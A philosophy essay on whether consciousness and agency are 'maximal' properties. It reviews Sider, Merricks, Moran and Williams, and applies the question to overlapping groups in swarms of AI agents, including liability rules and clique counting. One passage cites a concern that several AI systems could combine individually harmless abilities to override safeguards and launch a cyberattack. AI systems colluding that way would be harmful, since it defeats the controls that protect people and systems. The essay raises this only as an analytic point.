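Sider replies that being conscious is itself a maximal property, and so extrinsic. He begins with a parody about a large hunk of stone, which contains many portions that match ordinary rocks atom for atom but are not rocks. If being a rock were intrinsic, microphysical supervenience would again be false. Nobody would accept this argument, since the portions obviously fail to be rocks only because of the surrounding stone. Sider thinks we should say the same of Martha-minus, who fails to be conscious only because of Martha's finger. He adds that the "mark" can't show otherwise, because a rock could also exist alone in a universe.

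Merricks said in 1998 that his argument would work equally well with an oak that loses a branch, as long as there is one oak where we normally think there is one. The obvious conclusion is that a thing can fail to be an oak because it is still attached to another branch, not that the nature of oaks is independent of their atoms. So the parody shows that there is something to explain, but not that consciousness is extrinsic, because being conscious might differ from being a rock or an oak in this respect.

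Sider therefore gives three further arguments. One applies Lewis's duplicate test. Mary's parts match Martha-minus's down to their quarks and electrons, so the two are duplicates, and any property in which duplicates differ is extrinsic. This assumes that only tiny particles have basic properties. Merricks can reply that consciousness is a basic property of whole persons, in which case Mary and Martha-minus are not duplicates. Sider acknowledges this, and says he is not trying to convert people who already hold this view, only to show that the example gives nobody else a reason to adopt it.

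Another argument concerns our evidence that Martha-minus is not conscious. We normally decide whether something is conscious by looking at its behaviour, or sometimes at whether it has the right kind of brain. Martha-minus contains Martha's whole brain, and when Martha laughs, Martha-minus does whatever corresponds to laughing. She meets these standards, but we still judge that she is not conscious. Sider concludes that our reason must lie in the concept of consciousness, which applies only to the largest candidate in the vicinity. Whether something is conscious then depends partly on what else is around it, which makes consciousness an extrinsic property.

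This argument is difficult for Merricks, because it is hard to say how else we could know that the large parts are not conscious. But it is also a problem for Sider. If all the ordinary evidence suggests that Martha-minus is conscious, and only the rules for using the word "conscious" count against it, we could equally well conclude that she has experiences and that the word is misleading.

The last argument is a thought experiment. Sider thinks that for any object, there could have been a universe that contained only an intrinsic copy of it. A universe that contained only a copy of Martha-minus would contain a woman with nine fingers and a working brain. It seems plausible that she would be conscious, since she is not part of a larger conscious being. But she has all the same intrinsic properties as Martha-minus, who is not conscious, so consciousness must be extrinsic.

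Merricks accepts a principle much like this one and draws the opposite conclusion. In his 1998 paper, he infers that two universes could be exactly alike in their atoms but differ in what the atoms make up or in what the resulting objects are like. Applied to the two women, this means that a lone copy of Mary would be conscious, while a lone copy of Martha-minus, or the atoms that would make her up, would not yield a conscious being. Sider regards this as a good reason not to treat consciousness as intrinsic. He is more convincing here, because it is hard to believe that two solitary women with identical working brains could differ in this way when nothing outside either of them could explain the difference.

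### Conscious\*

Merricks had anticipated in 1998 that someone might deny that consciousness is intrinsic, and he argued that this would not help much. People who think consciousness depends on atoms expect it to depend on atoms that matter, and they would be dismayed to learn that it depended on how atoms light years away were arranged. Merricks says they should also be dismayed if it depends on whether a person's body includes one particular atom in a finger.

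Sider agrees that one atom could not make the difference between having experiences like his and being no more conscious than a doorknob. He responds by defining something as conscious\* if it has everything that consciousness requires apart from the condition about larger things, which in Martha-minus's case includes a working brain. Mary, Martha and Martha-minus are all conscious\*. The finger, or a single atom in it, affects only whether Martha-minus meets the further condition, and Sider calls her failure to meet it a technicality. He imagines people who use the concept of being conscious\* instead of our concept of consciousness, and he thinks they would not be missing any important feature of the world.

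Sider also denies that there is anything wrong with a large number of conscious\* beings in one chair. They share a brain and nearly all their other parts, and they think the same thoughts, so they don't get in each other's way, and their experiences aren't separate in any sense that should trouble us. The only awkward thing is that we don't say they are there, and we have a good practical reason not to. Sider concedes that believing in so many conscious\* creatures departs from ordinary opinion, but he thinks this is worth accepting to keep our confidence in microphysics, which has been extraordinarily successful at explaining larger things.

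Sider also describes a variant on which "conscious" is not maximal but "conscious being" is. Martha's large parts would then be conscious, but not conscious beings, because they are not "beings" in the relevant sense, which is close to "persons". He finds the difference unimpressive. The variant is more explicit, however, because it applies the ordinary word "conscious" to thousands of things in the chair, while the original version uses a word Sider invented.

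### Merricks's answer

Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, resists the comparison between being conscious and being a rock. He suggests that being a rock may be extrinsic while being conscious is not, or that the portions inside a stone may really be rocks, in which case we have been wrong about how many rocks there are. He thinks it would be much harder to accept that we are wrong about the number of conscious beings, partly because a haircut would then put an end to some of them. His own, more radical view is that there are no rocks, only atoms arranged in the shape of rocks, and that conscious beings are the only clear examples of objects with parts.

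He then turns to the rough definition of "maximal", on which large parts of an F are not Fs. Consider the property of having exactly mass M, where M is Martha's mass. Martha has it, and none of her large parts do, because each is a little lighter. The property therefore fits the rough definition, although nobody thinks that mass depends on one's surroundings. Having no parts is another example. So we can't infer that consciousness is extrinsic merely from the fact that large parts of conscious beings are not conscious. We also need Sider's claim that they lack consciousness *because* they are parts of something larger.

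That is correct, and it means that the intuition of one thinker per chair does not favour Sider's account over Merricks's. But mass is only a partial analogy for consciousness. Martha-minus lacks mass M because of an internal difference: she has fewer atoms than Martha. The puzzle about consciousness comes from comparing Martha-minus with Mary, who has exactly the same mass. No difference inside them explains why only Mary is conscious. Sider can at least point to Martha's finger, while Merricks has to leave it unexplained.

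Merricks then takes Sider to hold that to be conscious is to be conscious\* and not part of a larger conscious\* thing. On this view, being conscious feels exactly the same as being merely conscious\*, so Merricks argues that Sider could have said more simply that Martha and her large parts are all conscious. People found that simpler view incredible because it implies that so many beings have experiences, and calling all but one of them "merely conscious\*" changes the word we use for them but not their number.

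This renaming objection is stronger against some uses of Sider's idea than against others. It doesn't work well for houses, because we are convinced that we own one house, which Sider's account makes true, and nobody has a firm conviction about the number of house\*s on a plot of land. For consciousness, many of us are convinced that only one thing in the chair can feel the pain in Martha's foot, and we can state this without the word "conscious". Sider's account can make the sentence "there is one conscious being in the chair" true, but it doesn't make this conviction true, because it keeps every one of the beings that Merricks objects to. The objection doesn't affect Sider's defence of microphysical supervenience, though. If thousands of overlapping things do have experiences, then matching atoms always produce matching experiences, and Merricks's argument fails.

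Merricks also thinks that Sider's account conflicts with what we can learn by introspection. When Martha attends to her own experience, she seems able to tell that she is conscious. But if Martha-minus is conscious\*, her experience is exactly the same, and she will be just as confident that she is conscious. So either of them can learn by introspection only that she is conscious\*. Whether she is conscious depends on whether she is part of something slightly larger, and it is odd that she would have to look at her body to find out.

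A defender of Sider could reply that Martha can know by introspection that she has experiences, which is what matters, and that nobody expected introspection to show whether she is the largest thing that has them. This reply seems fair, but it makes "conscious" mean something that few people have ever meant by it.

Merricks then counts the intuitions that Sider's account keeps and gives up. It keeps the belief that the sentence "there is exactly one conscious entity wearing my shirt" is true. It gives up four others: that consciousness is intrinsic, that introspection can reveal it, that it can't depend on one atom in a finger, and that there are not many beings in the shirt with experiences just like one's own. Merricks doesn't claim that the tally settles the question, but he advises Sider to accept the simpler view that our ordinary count is wrong, which would let him keep the intuitions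 about introspection and intrinsicness.

Merricks and Sider end up disagreeing about what to give up. Merricks accepts that physics may be unable to explain consciousness in terms of atoms, and takes comfort that others already doubted it could, for other reasons. Sider would rather accept the large number of conscious\* beings. Merricks's argument therefore shows that we must give something up, but not that it must be microphysical supervenience. Sider's shows that someone can consistently keep supervenience if they accept all those conscious\* beings, which Merricks finds incredible.

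### Three claims that cannot all be true

Mørch sets out three claims that are jointly inconsistent on almost any theory of consciousness: consciousness is intrinsic, conscious systems do not overlap, and more fundamental properties constitute consciousness. Merricks keeps the first two and denies that atoms fix consciousness. Sider gives up intrinsicness, but if the renaming objection is right, he really gives up the claim that conscious systems do not overlap.

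At least one scientific theory, integrated information theory, includes a condition much like Sider's. It holds that a system is conscious only if it has more integrated information than any system that overlaps with it. Integrated information roughly measures how far a system constrains its own past and future states through the connections between its parts. Mørch imagines a grid of connected brains to which we keep adding more. Each new brain raises the grid's integrated information but not that of any individual brain. At some point, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the grid has more integrated information than any of the brains, and all of them stop being conscious at once. The last brain may be very far away and have no causal effect on most of them. This is close to the dependence on distant atoms that Merricks thought nobody would accept.

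Mørch does not treat this as a decisive objection to the theory, because rival theories of consciousness also have to give up one of the three claims. The theory is an example of people proposing such conditions for reasons unrelated to the meanings of words. But it selects the system with the most integrated information, while Sider's condition favours the larger of two overlapping candidates, so support for one does not count as support for the other.

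### Moran's middle position

In *Living without microphysical supervenience*, Moran tries to keep something close to all three claims. Moran accepts Merricks's argument in full, including the claims that consciousness is intrinsic and that Martha-minus is not conscious, but denies that consciousness is therefore independent of the atoms. On this account, Mary is conscious wholly in virtue of a property M of her atoms and their arrangement. Martha-minus has M too, but M does not make *her* conscious.

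This conflicts with an attractive principle about explanation. In an example Moran takes from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, if regular features and green eyes are what make one man handsome, they should do the same for any other man who has them. Moran rejects the principle by distinguishing grounds from background conditions. We can say that a spark causes a fire, and that oxygen lets it do so without being a further cause. Similarly, M makes a thing conscious provided that the thing is of the right kind, which might be a person. Mary is a person, but Martha-minus is only a large part of one, so she does not meet the condition.

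Mary and Martha-minus match atom for atom, so something outside them has to explain why only one of them is a person. Moran says that being a person is maximal and therefore extrinsic. Being conscious remains intrinsic, because a person is conscious wholly in virtue of M, which is an intrinsic property. The proposal depends on treating being a person as a condition for Mary's consciousness and not as part of what makes her conscious, since otherwise consciousness would be partly extrinsic.

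Sider objects to Moran that intrinsic properties should never differ between duplicates, and Mary and Martha-minus appear to be duplicates. Moran replies that such a difference is no more surprising than the claim that things with matching atoms can differ in consciousness, which the view already accepts, and that there are independent problems with Lewis's test. Moran also suggests that consciousness might itself be a basic property, in which case the two are not duplicates. This last suggestion fits badly with Moran's view that consciousness depends on the properties of atoms, since basic properties are supposed to be those on which everything else depends.

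The proposal escapes the renaming objection, because Martha-minus has no experiences under any name and there is only one subject in the chair. But the worry about the single atom comes back. Suppose that Martha-minus lacks only one atom from a finger. She has a working brain but no experiences, yet she would have been a person with a full mental life if that atom had never existed. Moran answers that it is no mystery why an atom should matter to whether something is a person, since being part of a larger person is an obvious reason for not being one. That is true when only the use of the word "person" is at stake, but it is much less obvious when the atom determines whether something has experiences. Sider introduced the notion of being conscious\* so that an atom in a finger would not have to make that difference.

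## Is agency a maximal property?

Sider and Merricks disagreed about consciousness, but a collective agent need not be conscious. The chain of grocery shops meets List and Pettit's conditions without feeling anything. Lewis-Martin argues that agency doesn't require a mind, and counts bacteria and plants as agents because they act to keep themselves alive. So Merricks's strongest objection, that thousands of conscious beings can't be sitting in one chair, doesn't apply directly to swarms, and overlapping groups that merely pursue a goal are easier to accept.

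A group is an agent\* if it meets every condition for agency except any condition about the larger groups it belongs to. All 5,036 groups in the running example are agents\*, but if agency is maximal, only the whole swarm is an agent. Neither Sider nor Merricks discusses companies or software in this context, so applying their arguments there goes beyond what they claimed.

### Companies, cartels and bands

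A company with twenty employees contains twenty groups that lack just one employee, and many more that lack two or three. Most of these groups could keep the business going, but we still count one company. Legal registration doesn't fully explain this, because we count unregistered groups the same way. Lewis-Martin points out that drug cartels are groups without any legal recognition, and police hunting a cartel of twenty people don't think they are hunting thousands of cartels. A band with five members doesn't contain five smaller bands, although any four of the musicians might get through a concert.

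A second reason comes from how we use names, because Sider's point about referring to a cat or a rock also applies to companies. If every nearly complete group of Acme's employees were a company, the name "Acme" would refer equally well to thousands of companies. "Acme has twenty employees" would be true of one of them and false of the others. Similarly, a user who asks whether the swarm has finished has a single thing in mind.

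"Agent" is also a counting noun, so it may be maximal like "company", but the evidence is weaker. Most people would deny that everyone at Acme except the receptionist is a company, but few have any opinion about whether that group is an agent, since "agent" in this sense is a philosopher's word. A general noun can also fail to be maximal when more specific nouns are. A house is an object, and so is all of the house except one window, but that part is not a house. Similarly, "agent" could fail to be maximal even if every noun for a particular kind of collective agent is maximal.

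### Agents inside agents

The main argument against maximality is that agency depends on what a thing can do. Lewis-Martin defines an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. This definition doesn't mention any larger system. The nineteen members of the swarm other than worker 7 can search, write code and revise their plan, and it is hard to see how adding worker 7 could take that ability away.

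Sider could reply that a dictionary wouldn't mention larger houses when defining a house either, because the people who write definitions have ordinary cases in mind. This seems right, so the absence of a maximality condition from definitions of agency proves little. It does mean that anyone who wants to add the condition needs a reason, and so far the only reasons given are that it would make agents easier to count and refer to.

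Many agents also have other agents as parts. A federation and its member states each have a government that makes decisions. A firm's divisions have their own budgets, and their managers choose between suppliers. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, treats this as a broad pattern that includes corporations and their departments, and states and their citizens. The swarm fits too, since each of its workers is an agent.

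Sider's definition excludes only large parts, so it doesn't exclude most departments and workers. But some large parts are agents. Prussia contained most of the people and land of the German Empire, and it still had its own parliament, budget and laws. If size were all that mattered, Prussia would have stopped being an agent when it joined the empire.

Williams (2011), in *Part-Intrinsicality*, considers a rule that being a proper part of an F disqualifies something from being an F. His two possible exceptions are the Pope's crown, which is said to consist of three crowns, and an imaginary person composed of highly intelligent micro-organisms. Restricting the rule to large parts would not fix it, because we also want to exclude some small ones. Williams assumes that a person extends through time and has earlier and later stages as parts. If someone had died after her first year as a person,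 that one-year stage would have been a whole person. When she lives on, we don't think that a second, short-lived person perished at the end of that year. Likewise, the first hour of a swarm's ten-hour run is a small part of the run, but it would have been the whole of an agent if the user had cancelled the task at that point.

Williams suggests keeping the rule as a norm with exceptions, so that anyone who claims an exception has to explain it on specific, principled grounds. Prussia's exception is easy to explain, but there is no obvious explanation for the nineteen. He admits the result is messy and doubts there is a general account of the exceptions.

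### Sharing the whole's goals and decisions

A footnote in Merricks's reply to Sider contains the beginnings of such an explanation. Merricks reads Sider's condition as excluding only parts that have "the same thoughts" as the larger thing. If billions of conscious entities composed a larger thinker, as cells compose a body, each would have its own thoughts and the condition would not exclude any of them. A version for agency would be:

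x is an agent if and only if x is an agent\* and x is not part of a larger agent\* that has the same goals and decisions.

Prussia passes because its parliament made decisions that the empire did not. The nineteen are following the plan of the twenty, so they fail.

This might look circular. Only agents make decisions, so we would have to know that the whole is an agent before we could identify its decisions. We can avoid this circularity as Sider does for houses. Let a decision\* be whatever plays the role of a decision in an agent\*, such as the orchestrator's entry on the task list. Every agent\* has goals\* and decisions\* by definition, so we can identify these before settling which agents\* are agents.

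It is harder to say when two decisions are the same. Asking whether there was one act of deciding or two works better than comparing content, because a content test would imply that a division that agreed with its parent company about everything was not an agent until their first disagreement. When the orchestrator adds a task to the list, that single entry is the decision\* of both the twenty and the nineteen. When a division and its parent both drop a supplier, their managers hold separate meetings, so there are two acts of deciding. The condition then excludes the nineteen and keeps the division, without assuming in advance which groups are agents.

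Voting is a problem for this version. Suppose the swarm uses a disputed price list only if more than half of its members vote for it. The vote is ten to ten, with worker 7 against, so the swarm rejects the list. Among the other nineteen, the vote was ten to nine in favour. If that counts as a decision\* of the nineteen, it differs from the swarm's decision, and the nineteen are a separate agent that wanted the list.

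The natural reply is that the nineteen did not decide anything, because no procedure counted their votes separately and their majority had no effect. But if they have no decisions\* of their own and don't share the whole group's, they are not an agent\* while worker 7 is voting, and we don't need a maximality condition to exclude them. So maximality matters most for swarms like the running example, in which one orchestrator decides and the decision belongs equally to every group that follows it.

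Lewis-Martin proposes a way to draw an agent's boundary without mentioning other agents. An agent must be "operationally closed", meaning its processes produce and sustain one another, as a plant's roots, stem and leaves do. The sun also sustains the plant, but it is outside the boundary because the plant doesn't sustain it in return. In the swarm, worker 7 and the other workers help one another, so a boundary that leaves worker 7 out seems to be in the wrong place.

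However, Lewis-Martin also requires the system to fail if one of its processes stops. John and Jane, a couple who agree to paint their house together, are not a group agent on this account, because Jane could carry on without John. The swarm could carry on without worker 7, so it would not be an agent either. Treating searching as the process that matters, whoever does it, would avoid this problem, but the other nineteen workers search too, so closure would give no reason to prefer the twenty. The account works better when members have different jobs. If John finds the customers and Jane does the painting, their business fails if either leaves, and neither alone is an agent of that kind.

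One group can also have several sets of goals. Lewis-Martin reports the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's view that John and Jane could have a painting group, a book club and a band, which would be three group agents with the same members. If the nineteen also ran a separate project with its own message board, they would be an agent in that project but would only share in the whole group's decisions in the original one. We therefore have to apply the condition to each project separately, and the question of whether a group is an agent may have no single answer.

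### "Acts purposively" and "an agent"

In the variant Sider describes, the noun phrase "conscious being" is maximal but the adjective "conscious" is not. He adds that when people say how many things there are, they usually leave out objects that no ordinary noun describes. So "there is only one conscious thing in the chair" could be true in everyday speech, even if thousands of large parts of the person sitting there were conscious.

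We could draw the same distinction for agency and say that all 5,036 groups act purposively but only one of them is an agent. The argument from what a group can do supports the first claim, and the arguments from counting and naming support the second. This would also make "agent" work like "company" and "band", without implying that the nineteen are any less capable than they seem.

The distinction is more useful here than it was for consciousness, because different practical questions depend on the two phrases. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* mentions the risk that several AI systems might combine their individually harmless abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Whether nineteen agents can do this depends on their abilities, so it would be a serious mistake to tell a security team that the nineteen are safe because they don't together count as an agent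 while a twentieth is running. The noun "agent" matters when someone has to count the agents, name one or send it an instruction.

Merricks's complaint about renaming applies here too, since all of the groups still do everything an agent does. But it is a less serious problem than it was for consciousness, because nobody is convinced that only one group in a swarm can be working towards a report. It is better to conclude that being an agent is plausibly maximal among groups that share the same goals and decisions, while acting purposively is not.

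### Is agency almost intrinsic?

If being an agent is maximal, then whether a group is an agent depends on its surroundings. But agency doesn't seem to depend on surroundings in the way that being near a river does. Williams offers an explanation of this for persons, though his main interest is a puzzle about survival. Suppose that a machine destroys someone's body on Earth and sends her psychological states to a replica on Mars, and that we think she survives. Now suppose that the machine makes two replicas instead. Each is related to her exactly as the single replica was, so if survival is intrinsic, she seems to survive twice. Maximality threatens to undermine this argument, because it implies that being a person is not strictly intrinsic.

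Williams proposes a weaker notion, on which a thing has a property F *part-intrinsically* if every possible duplicate of it is at least part of an F, where everything counts as a part of itself. The property F is part-intrinsic if everything that could be an F has F part-intrinsically. For example, an intact apple contains a duplicate of an apple with a slice missing. That duplicate is not a second apple, but it is part of an apple, which is all Williams requires. If the duplicate existed alone, there would be no larger apple for it to be part of, so it would have to be an apple itself.

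For a swarm, the principle would mean that a duplicate of a collective agent is always at least part of a collective agent. This fits the running example well, since sixteen members are an agent when they run alone and part of one when the other four are also running.

The principle also suits groups better than Sider's idea that maximal properties depend on what happens at a thing's borders. In Williams's example, the Sun and the inner rocky planets would be a solar system on their own, but the gas giants prevent them from being one, even though they are far away and could be farther still. The extra parts therefore matter whether or not they touch the rest. The members of a swarm may be similarly spread out, on machines in different countries.

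However, a group of AI agents might match the members of a collective agent without working together. Suppose a prankster starts twenty AI agents on machines arranged exactly like the swarm's, and feeds each one a recording of the messages its counterpart received from the board. If the software runs the same way, each agent takes the same steps as its counterpart, but nothing any agent writes reaches the others. The twenty agents are neither a collective agent nor part of one. Williams defines duplicates for this purpose by their microphysical properties and their arrangement in space and time, so the twenty agents appear to be duplicates of the swarm's members, and the principle fails.

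We could rescue it by counting the message board and the connections to it as parts of the swarm. The prankster's set-up would then not be a duplicate, because it has no board. This is reasonable, since the board holds much of what the swarm believes, but it means that a collective agent includes more than its members. Otherwise we would need an exception like the one Williams makes for fruit that exactly matches an apple but has different ancestors, which some philosophers would deny is an apple.

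Almost-intrinsicality explains why agency seems to depend on what a group is like inside, but it doesn't tell us which parts of an agent are themselves agents. It requires a division that exactly matches an independent firm to be part of an agent, and the division meets that requirement by belonging to a larger firm. Whether the division is also an agent still depends on its goals and decisions.

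### Removing one worker

If agency is maximal, a group can become an agent without any change in its members. Suppose an engineer shuts down worker 7 at noon. Just before noon, the other nineteen are an agent\* but not an agent, because they belong to the swarm of twenty. Immediately after the shutdown, they are an agent, although none of them has yet read or written anything new.

The engineer could get the same result without shutting anything down by starting an exact copy of the nineteen, with the same instructions and records, in another data centre. The copy would be an agent, but the original nineteen would not, even though they match it in every internal respect. Sider's argument about a lone copy of Martha-minus has the same structure, but software makes the case less fanciful.

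Gaining a property in this way is not always odd. A woman can become the oldest person in her village because her neighbour dies. So the test is a problem only for people who think that acquiring agency, unlike becoming the oldest, should involve some change in the group.

Merricks gives a reason to think so in another paper, *Replies* (2003). He is answering Cian Dorr, who had defended Sider by denying that the merely conscious\* parts of a person have any experiences. Merricks replies that this avoids having many thinkers in his chair only by making whether those parts have experiences depend on a single atom. He also rejects a compromise on which the parts are faintly conscious, because it would fill him with "an army of drowsy half-conscious dimwits".

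One option is that the nineteen already had everything that matters about being an agent before worker 7 was shut down, so the shutdown changed only what we call them. Someone who accepts List and Pettit's functional account can easily accept this, since it requires only that many overlapping groups have the same abilities. The compromise has no appeal, because the nineteen have those abilities in full.

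The other option is that an agent has something important that a mere agent\* lacks, such as responsibility for harm or interests that others ought to respect. The engineer would then have given this to the nineteen by switching off something else. This should trouble anyone who thinks that agency itself brings moral standing. They would do better to say that being an agent\* brings moral standing, or to deny that agency is maximal.

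Lewis-Martin, on whose account agents mark out their own boundaries and are agents whether or not any observer judges them to be, faces a different problem. If "agent" is maximal mainly because this makes counting easier, then whether the nineteen are an agent depends partly on how people use the word. Lewis-Martin could accept this about the word and say that being an agent\* is what doesn't depend on observers, but then the boundary would no longer select one group.

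### Responsibility and the law

Whether a group is an agent can matter a good deal when something goes wrong. Lewis-Martin compares a crime by a group of friends with one by a corporation. We work out what each friend did and hold them to account individually. In the corporation's case, we also have to deal with the group itself, and its members may deserve some leniency if its structure put pressure on them. To prevent another crime, we may need to restructure the corporation or change its incentives, whereas with the friends we would try to influence individuals.

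Suppose the swarm causes harm and worker 7 had argued against the plan. A simple maximality rule makes the twenty the only collective agent, so the responsible group includes worker 7. This may be acceptable, as a company is liable for what it does even if one director voted against it. But suppose instead that the other nineteen had agreed on a harmful plan and hidden it from worker 7. A rule based only on size would still deny that the nineteen were an agent. The version based on goals and decisions gives the better result, because the plan belongs to the nineteen and not to the whole swarm.

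The simple rule would also give owners a way to evade liability. If a court held the nineteen responsible as an agent, their owner could connect a twentieth worker and argue that the nineteen were no longer one. The law can prevent this by treating a group as the same agent when its membership changes, as it does with companies. It would have to allow for changes made by different owners, since Srinivasan (2026) notes that a primary AI agent often delegates work to specialised agents built by other companies. If worker 7 belonged to another firm, for example, that firm could turn the nineteen into an agent under the simple rule by withdrawing its service. Srinivasan argues that the liability rules now being developed assume a single agent and so don't fit such systems.

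Lawmakers could instead avoid the question of natural boundaries. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes a legal entity called the A-corp, which could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. People would own it, and AI systems would run it in whatever groups they chose. The proposal relies on AI agents needing resources, especially computing power, which legal authorities could find and confiscate if an A-corp held them in its own name. A court could then penalise the entity behind the swarm without deciding whether the nineteen or the twenty were the agent. But it would still need to know which group made the harmful decision before ordering changes to prevent a recurrence.

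## Does choosing the largest candidate always leave one agent?

Even if agency is a maximal property, a swarm may contain more than one collective agent. A maximality rule excludes a group only when a larger group contains it, so it does not decide between two overlapping groups if neither contains the other. The rule also picks the wrong group if the largest one that passes the test for agency includes far too much.

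### The rule in exact form

Let C be the collection of all groups of two or more AI agents that are agents\*. Write G ⊂ H when H has every member of G and at least one more. The simplest rule is then:

G is an agent if and only if G is in C and there is no H in C such that G ⊂ H.

Groups that meet this condition are the survivors. The rule is cruder than Sider's, which concerns only *slightly* larger things. It also applies whether or not the larger group has the same goals and makes the same decisions.

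If there are finitely many AI agents, the rule never excludes every candidate. From any group in C, we can move to a larger group in C that contains it, if there is one, and repeat. Each move adds at least one member, so the moves must end, and the last group is a survivor.

In the running example, C contains 5,036 groups. One of them is the whole swarm of twenty, which contains all the others, so it is the only survivor. In general, whether only one group survives depends on whether C includes the union of the candidates, which is the group of everyone who belongs to at least one of them. If C includes the union, the union contains every other candidate and is the only survivor. If not, no candidate contains all the others, so at least two survive.

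### Agents with members in common

Suppose two swarms are preparing bids for the same contract for rival firms. Each has an orchestrator and nine workers. Both firms use the same verifier, an agent that checks the figures in each bid and keeps the two sets of findings apart. Neither swarm can submit a bid the verifier has not checked. Each swarm together with the verifier has a goal, a record and the means to act, so both groups of eleven are agents\*. All twenty-one together are not an agent\*, because they have no common plan and the two swarms are trying to beat each other. The rule therefore leaves two agents, which share the verifier.

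This answer seems right. We would say the same about two companies that share an accountant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the problem of the many makes a similar point about a row of townhouses, which can contain seven houses even if the neighbours' walls overlap.

Two agents can share far more than this. Francescotti (2019), in *Maximality, Function, and the Many*, describes C. S. Sutton's example of conjoined twins of an alien species who share most of a brain. Each twin also has a small region of their own that does the reflective thinking, so we count two minds. Similarly, two orchestrators might use the same eighteen workers for unrelated tasks. Each orchestrator forms a group of nineteen with the workers, and the two groups pursue different plans. A rule against massively overlapping agents would wrongly exclude one of these groups. It also wouldn't specify which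 one, a weakness that Jones notes in the parallel rule for clouds.

The maximality rule does worse when an orchestrator can direct only a limited number of workers. Suppose a swarm has an orchestrator and twenty interchangeable workers, but the orchestrator can direct only nineteen at a time. If the orchestrator and any nineteen workers are an agent\*, but the full group of twenty-one is not, then the rule selects twenty groups, each omitting a different worker. Any two of them share nineteen of their twenty members. Most people would instead say there is one swarm with a spare worker.

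One could reply that the full group is an agent\* after all, as a football squad is a team even though only eleven can play at once. Maximality would then select only the full group. But the claim that the full group is an agent\* has to follow from what agency requires, since maximality doesn't determine which groups are candidates. Jones raises the same difficulty for clouds. When two candidates overlap, their fusion is not generally a candidate, and it isn't obvious why a large overlap should make it one.

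Thomas Sattig, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses, treats a mountain as the maximal fusion of all the mountain candidates. If we merged overlapping groups in this way, the swarm with a spare worker would be a single agent. But merging would also combine the rival bidders into one group whose members work against each other.

### A condition that rules out overlap

The rule never leaves overlapping agents if the union of any two groups in C that share a member is also in C.

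To prove this, suppose that two different survivors, G and H, share a member. By the condition, their union is in C. Since G and H are different, at least one of them lacks a member that the other has. Say it is G. The union then has every member of G and at least one more, so G is not a survivor, which contradicts what we supposed. The same argument applies if it is H.

When the condition holds, each AI agent belongs to at most one collective agent, so thirty AI agents could form at most fifteen collective agents. The running example meets the condition, because if two groups each contain the orchestrator and at least fifteen workers, so does their union. All the candidates share the orchestrator, so any two of them overlap and only one can be maximal. The rival bidders do not meet the condition, because both groups include the verifier but their union is not an agent\*.

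### Thirty agents, two criteria

The condition's effect is clearest when we apply two criteria for being an agent\* to the same AI agents. Two AI agents are in contact if they exchange messages directly. On the first criterion, a group is an agent\* if messages can get from any member to any other through members of the group. On the second, every member must be in contact with every other member. Both criteria ignore goals and beliefs, so neither is a serious account of agency, but each captures something we might want from a group. The first ensures that information can reach everyone, and the second ensures that nobody depends on a go-between.

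Suppose thirty AI agents are divided into ten triples, and each agent is in contact with the twenty-seven agents outside its triple but not with the other two inside it.

Under the first criterion, choosing the largest candidate leaves one group. Two members of the same triple can always pass messages through someone in another triple, so all thirty together form an agent\* that contains every other candidate.

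On the second criterion, a group can't include two members of the same triple. The largest possible groups therefore have one member from each triple, and we cannot add anyone to such a group, because every remaining agent is in a triple with someone who already belongs to it. There are three choices for each of the ten triples, so the number of survivors is

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

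Each of the thirty AI agents belongs to 19,683 of them.

The number of survivors has little to do with the number of candidates. The first criterion allows any group that doesn't lie within a single triple, which is more than a billion groups, and only one survives. The second allows only about a million, and 59,049 survive. The results differ because only the first criterion meets the union condition. If A is in contact with B, and B with C, messages can get from A to C even if A and C are not in contact.

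Moon and Moser (1965), in *On Cliques in Graphs*, proved that no other arrangement of thirty agents would leave more survivors on the second criterion. In their terms, the AI agents are the nodes of a graph, the contacts are its edges, and each survivor is a clique, meaning a group of nodes that are all joined to each other and that we cannot enlarge. For n nodes, where n is at least 2, the greatest possible number of cliques is

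- 3^(n/3) if n is divisible by 3;
- 4 × 3^((n−4)/3) if dividing n by 3 leaves a remainder of 1;
- 2 × 3^((n−2)/3) if it leaves a remainder of 2.

For twenty agents the maximum is 1,458, and for three hundred it is a number with forty-eight digits.

Moon and Moser's proof starts with two nodes, x and y, that are not joined. If y belongs to more cliques than x, we can increase the total by giving x the same connections as y. If the graph already has the maximum number of cliques, x and y must belong to equally many, and copying connections leaves the total unchanged. Repeated copying eventually sorts the nodes into blocks, with each node joined to every node outside its block and to none inside it. A clique then takes one node from each block, so the number of cliques is the product of the block sizes. That product is greatest when as many blocks as possible have three nodes. With six nodes,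 for example, two blocks of three give nine cliques, while three blocks of two give eight. Moon and Moser also show that only this arrangement reaches the maximum.

Limiting the size of cliques would not remove the problem. If no more than five of the thirty agents could all be in contact with each other, the arrangement with the most cliques would be five blocks of six, with each agent in contact with everyone outside its own block. That gives 6⁵ = 7,776 cliques.

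Wood (2011), in *On the number of maximal independent sets in a graph*, reports that Miller and Muller proved the same theorem independently in 1960. Wood states it for groups in which no two nodes are joined, which is equivalent if we swap contact with lack of contact. He notes that the maximum number of such groups also limits how long various algorithms take to list them all. So on the second criterion, even listing the survivors could take far too long in the worst case.

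Ordinary swarms are unlikely to have this arrangement, but the two criteria can disagree about simpler arrangements. In Moonshot AI's swarm, each subagent reports only to the orchestrator. With 300 subagents, the first criterion leaves one group of 301, while the second leaves 300 pairs, each with the orchestrator and one subagent. In the running example, everyone reads and writes to one message board. If that counts as contact, both criteria leave only the whole swarm. Which criterion is right therefore matters more for swarms that rely more on go-betweens.

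### Bystanders

The opposite danger is that the rule leaves one agent that is much larger than we had in mind. In the running example, the total of 5,036 covers only groups drawn from the twenty. But we could form a larger group by adding to the whole swarm a neighbour's home assistant that has never exchanged a message with any of them. That group still includes the orchestrator and at least fifteen workers, so it seems to meet the stipulated condition. If it is an agent\*, the swarm is not an agent, because a larger agent\* contains it.

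Suppose that adding a bystander never stops something from being an agent\*, and that C can include mixed groups of AI agents, people and machines. We can then add the user, the servers, the neighbours and everything else, one at a time. Each addition produces a larger candidate, until the only one left is the group of everything, which has a sum according to universalism. We would get the same result if the world contained a thousand unrelated swarms.

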